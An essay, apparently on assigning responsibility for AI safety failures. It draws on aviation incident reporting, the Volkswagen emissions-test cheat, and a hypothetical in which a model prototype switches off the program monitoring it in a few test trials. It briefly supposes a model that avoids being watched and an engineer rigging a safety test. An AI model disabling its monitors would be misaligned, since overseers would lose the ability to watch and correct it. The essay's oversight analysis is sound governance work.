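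AI companies could use something similar. An engineer who realises that she left a test connected to the internet has a strong reason to fix it quietly. Under a protected system she would have a reason to report it, and other laboratories that used the same contractor could check their own tests. The body collecting the reports would have to be separate from the regulator, as NASA is. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous, because only a few people may know about any one experiment. The system also wouldn't have uncovered every break-in of 2026, because people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

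Thompson would object to extending this leniency to everyone. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge any individual official. It declined partly because its chairmen feared that naming people would destroy the commission. He thinks this made the report a worse guide for future decision makers. Leniency is compatible with judging individuals if it covers only honest mistakes that people report promptly. An official who ignored 50 reports about a chart would still have to explain himself, even if a pilot who misread it kept her licence.

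### Sending an engineer to prison

James Liang worked on a diesel engine that Volkswagen planned to sell in the United States. When he and his colleagues realised that it couldn't meet American pollution limits while remaining attractive to customers, they designed software that detected when the car was undergoing an official emissions test. The car reduced its pollution during the test and released far more on the road. Volkswagen sold more than half a million diesel cars with this kind of software in the United States.

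Liang pleaded guilty in 2016 and helped prosecutors. A judge still sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, ten times what prosecutors had asked for. His lawyers argued that he wasn't the mastermind. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled American regulators, got seven years. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but he was in Germany, which doesn't normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

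Liang's punishment was defensible. He knew what the software was for, had some control over it, and took part in the deception for years. Punishing him also gave engineers elsewhere a good reason to refuse when a manager asks them to cheat. An AI engineer who secretly altered a safety test so that a dangerous model passed would deserve a similar punishment.

But Liang's case is a poor model for most AI accidents. An engineer who misconfigures a test hasn't deceived anyone, and the threat of prison would mainly lead her colleagues to delete the evidence. Individual punishment also tends to fall on people whose names are on the work and whom prosecutors can reach, as they could reach Liang because he lived in California. If the engineer goes to prison while the people who set an impossible deadline keep their bonuses, the company has little reason to set realistic ones.

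### Why responsibility isn't a fixed sum

Engineers sometimes worry that blaming leaders will excuse engineers, and leaders may hope that blaming engineers will excuse them. Both assume that responsibility has a fixed total, so that more for one person leaves less for the rest. This is true of compensation. If a company and its contractor cause $10 million of damage, the victim should receive $10 million in total, so whatever one pays reduces what the other owes.

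One person's blame does not seem to shrink because someone else is also at fault. Suppose an engineer sees an alarm, understands it, and could easily report it, but goes home instead. She deserves serious blame. Now suppose that, unknown to her, a manager saw the same alarm and also went home. Her knowledge, her ability to act, and her choice are unchanged, so it is hard to see why his inaction should halve her guilt. Similarly, few people think a hired killer is only half as guilty as one who acts alone.

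Similarly, a person's duty to prevent a catastrophe need not shrink when others share it. A company can give a manager a duty to check every alarm without cancelling the engineer's duty to report them. If each person's duty shrank as more people shared it, a company could make all its employees nearly blameless by hiring enough people to watch the same screen.

Adding a skilled security team reduces an engineer's tasks but doesn't divide her responsibility. If she knows that the team tests every network barrier, she doesn't have to test them herself, but she may rely on the team only while she has good reason to think it is doing its job. If she notices that a barrier is open, she has to tell someone, however many specialists the company employs.

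The bystander experiments suggest that people feel less responsible when others share their duty, even though sharing it doesn't reduce their responsibility. Giving the same duty to more people may therefore produce less action. The best solution is to give each person a different duty, so that nobody can assume a colleague has already done it.

### An alarming result on a Friday

Suppose an engineer runs a routine test three days before her company starts a large training run. In three of 200 trials, a small prototype of the new model switches off the program monitoring it. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the model really tends to do this and an 80% chance that the test is faulty. Finding out would take five days, so the run would start two days late. At $2 an hour for each of the run's 50,000 chips, the delay would cost $4.8 million.

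The delay is worthwhile if ignoring a real fault would do more than $24 million of harm on average, since a fifth of $24 million is $4.8 million. A powerful model that avoids being watched could easily do that much harm. The outcome depends on who has to decide. The table applies the four questions about knowledge, power, motive and accountability.

| Who decides | Do they know by Monday? | Can they stop the run? | Do they have reason to? | Does anyone hold them to account? |
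|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | Yes | Yes, if the company lets them | Somewhat | Hardly anyone |
| Leadership alone | Only if the news reaches them | Yes | Less, because delay is expensive | The board, and perhaps a court |
| Government alone | Probably not | Only with a clear legal power | Usually | Voters and courts, slowly |
| All three, with separate duties | Yes | Yes | At least one probably does | Yes, for a specific duty each |

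If engineers alone decide whether to stop a run, responsibility can be lost among them. When 20 people can open a test result, each may suppose that someone closer to the test is dealing with it. If one engineer does stop the run, a colleague with equal authority who disagrees can start it again. Many of the engineers own shares and have worked on the run for months, which gives them reasons to continue. If the run goes badly, each can truthfully say that any of the others could have stopped it.

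Suppose responsibility rests with company leaders alone, and an engineer reports a worrying test result to her manager on Friday evening. He sends a summary upwards, adding, correctly, that the test is probably faulty. On Sunday night the chief executive reads that there is a minor anomaly in the monitoring tests. The officials who launched the space shuttle Challenger also hadn't heard that engineers objected. The chief executive could stop the run with one message, but she has promised investors a new model by spring and a rival is about to release one. A good chief executive would ask to see the trials, so leaving responsibility with leaders works only if the company has a good chief executive.

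If responsibility rests with the government alone, the company's staff have no duty beyond obeying the law. An agency may have approved the run in October, before this test existed. Nobody has to report the result as an incident, because nothing has escaped and nobody is hurt. Even if the engineer calls an official on Saturday, the official needs time to find an expert and a legal basis for stopping the run. Governments are better suited to setting conditions months ahead, such as a rule that no run may start while a serious test result is unexplained. But someone inside the company still has to apply that rule on Monday morning.

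In the last arrangement, the engineer must send the result on Friday to a named executive and to a government inspector who works in the building. She may delay the start of the run by up to two days on her own authority. The executive must look at the trials herself, not just a summary, and sign a decision that gives her reasons. The inspector can extend the delay but can't order the run to begin, so the company can't treat his silence as permission.

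False alarms would be affordable. If the company's 20 engineers delayed 64% of safe runs by the full two days, the delays would add an average of about $3.1 million per run, or about 1.4% of the $216 million cost of a 90-day run on these chips.

Each person would also be responsible for something specific. An engineer who hides the result has failed in her duty even if the executive would have ignored it. An executive who signs without looking can't blame the engineer, who reported the result, or the inspector, who had a different job.

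The arrangement's greatest weakness is that the executive and the inspector may rely on each other. Suppose each, working alone, would wrongly allow a dangerous run 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both make that mistake only 9% of the time. But if each checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and their error rates rise to 60%, both are wrong 36% of the time, which is worse than having one careful person. A simple precaution would be to have each write down a judgement before seeing the other's.
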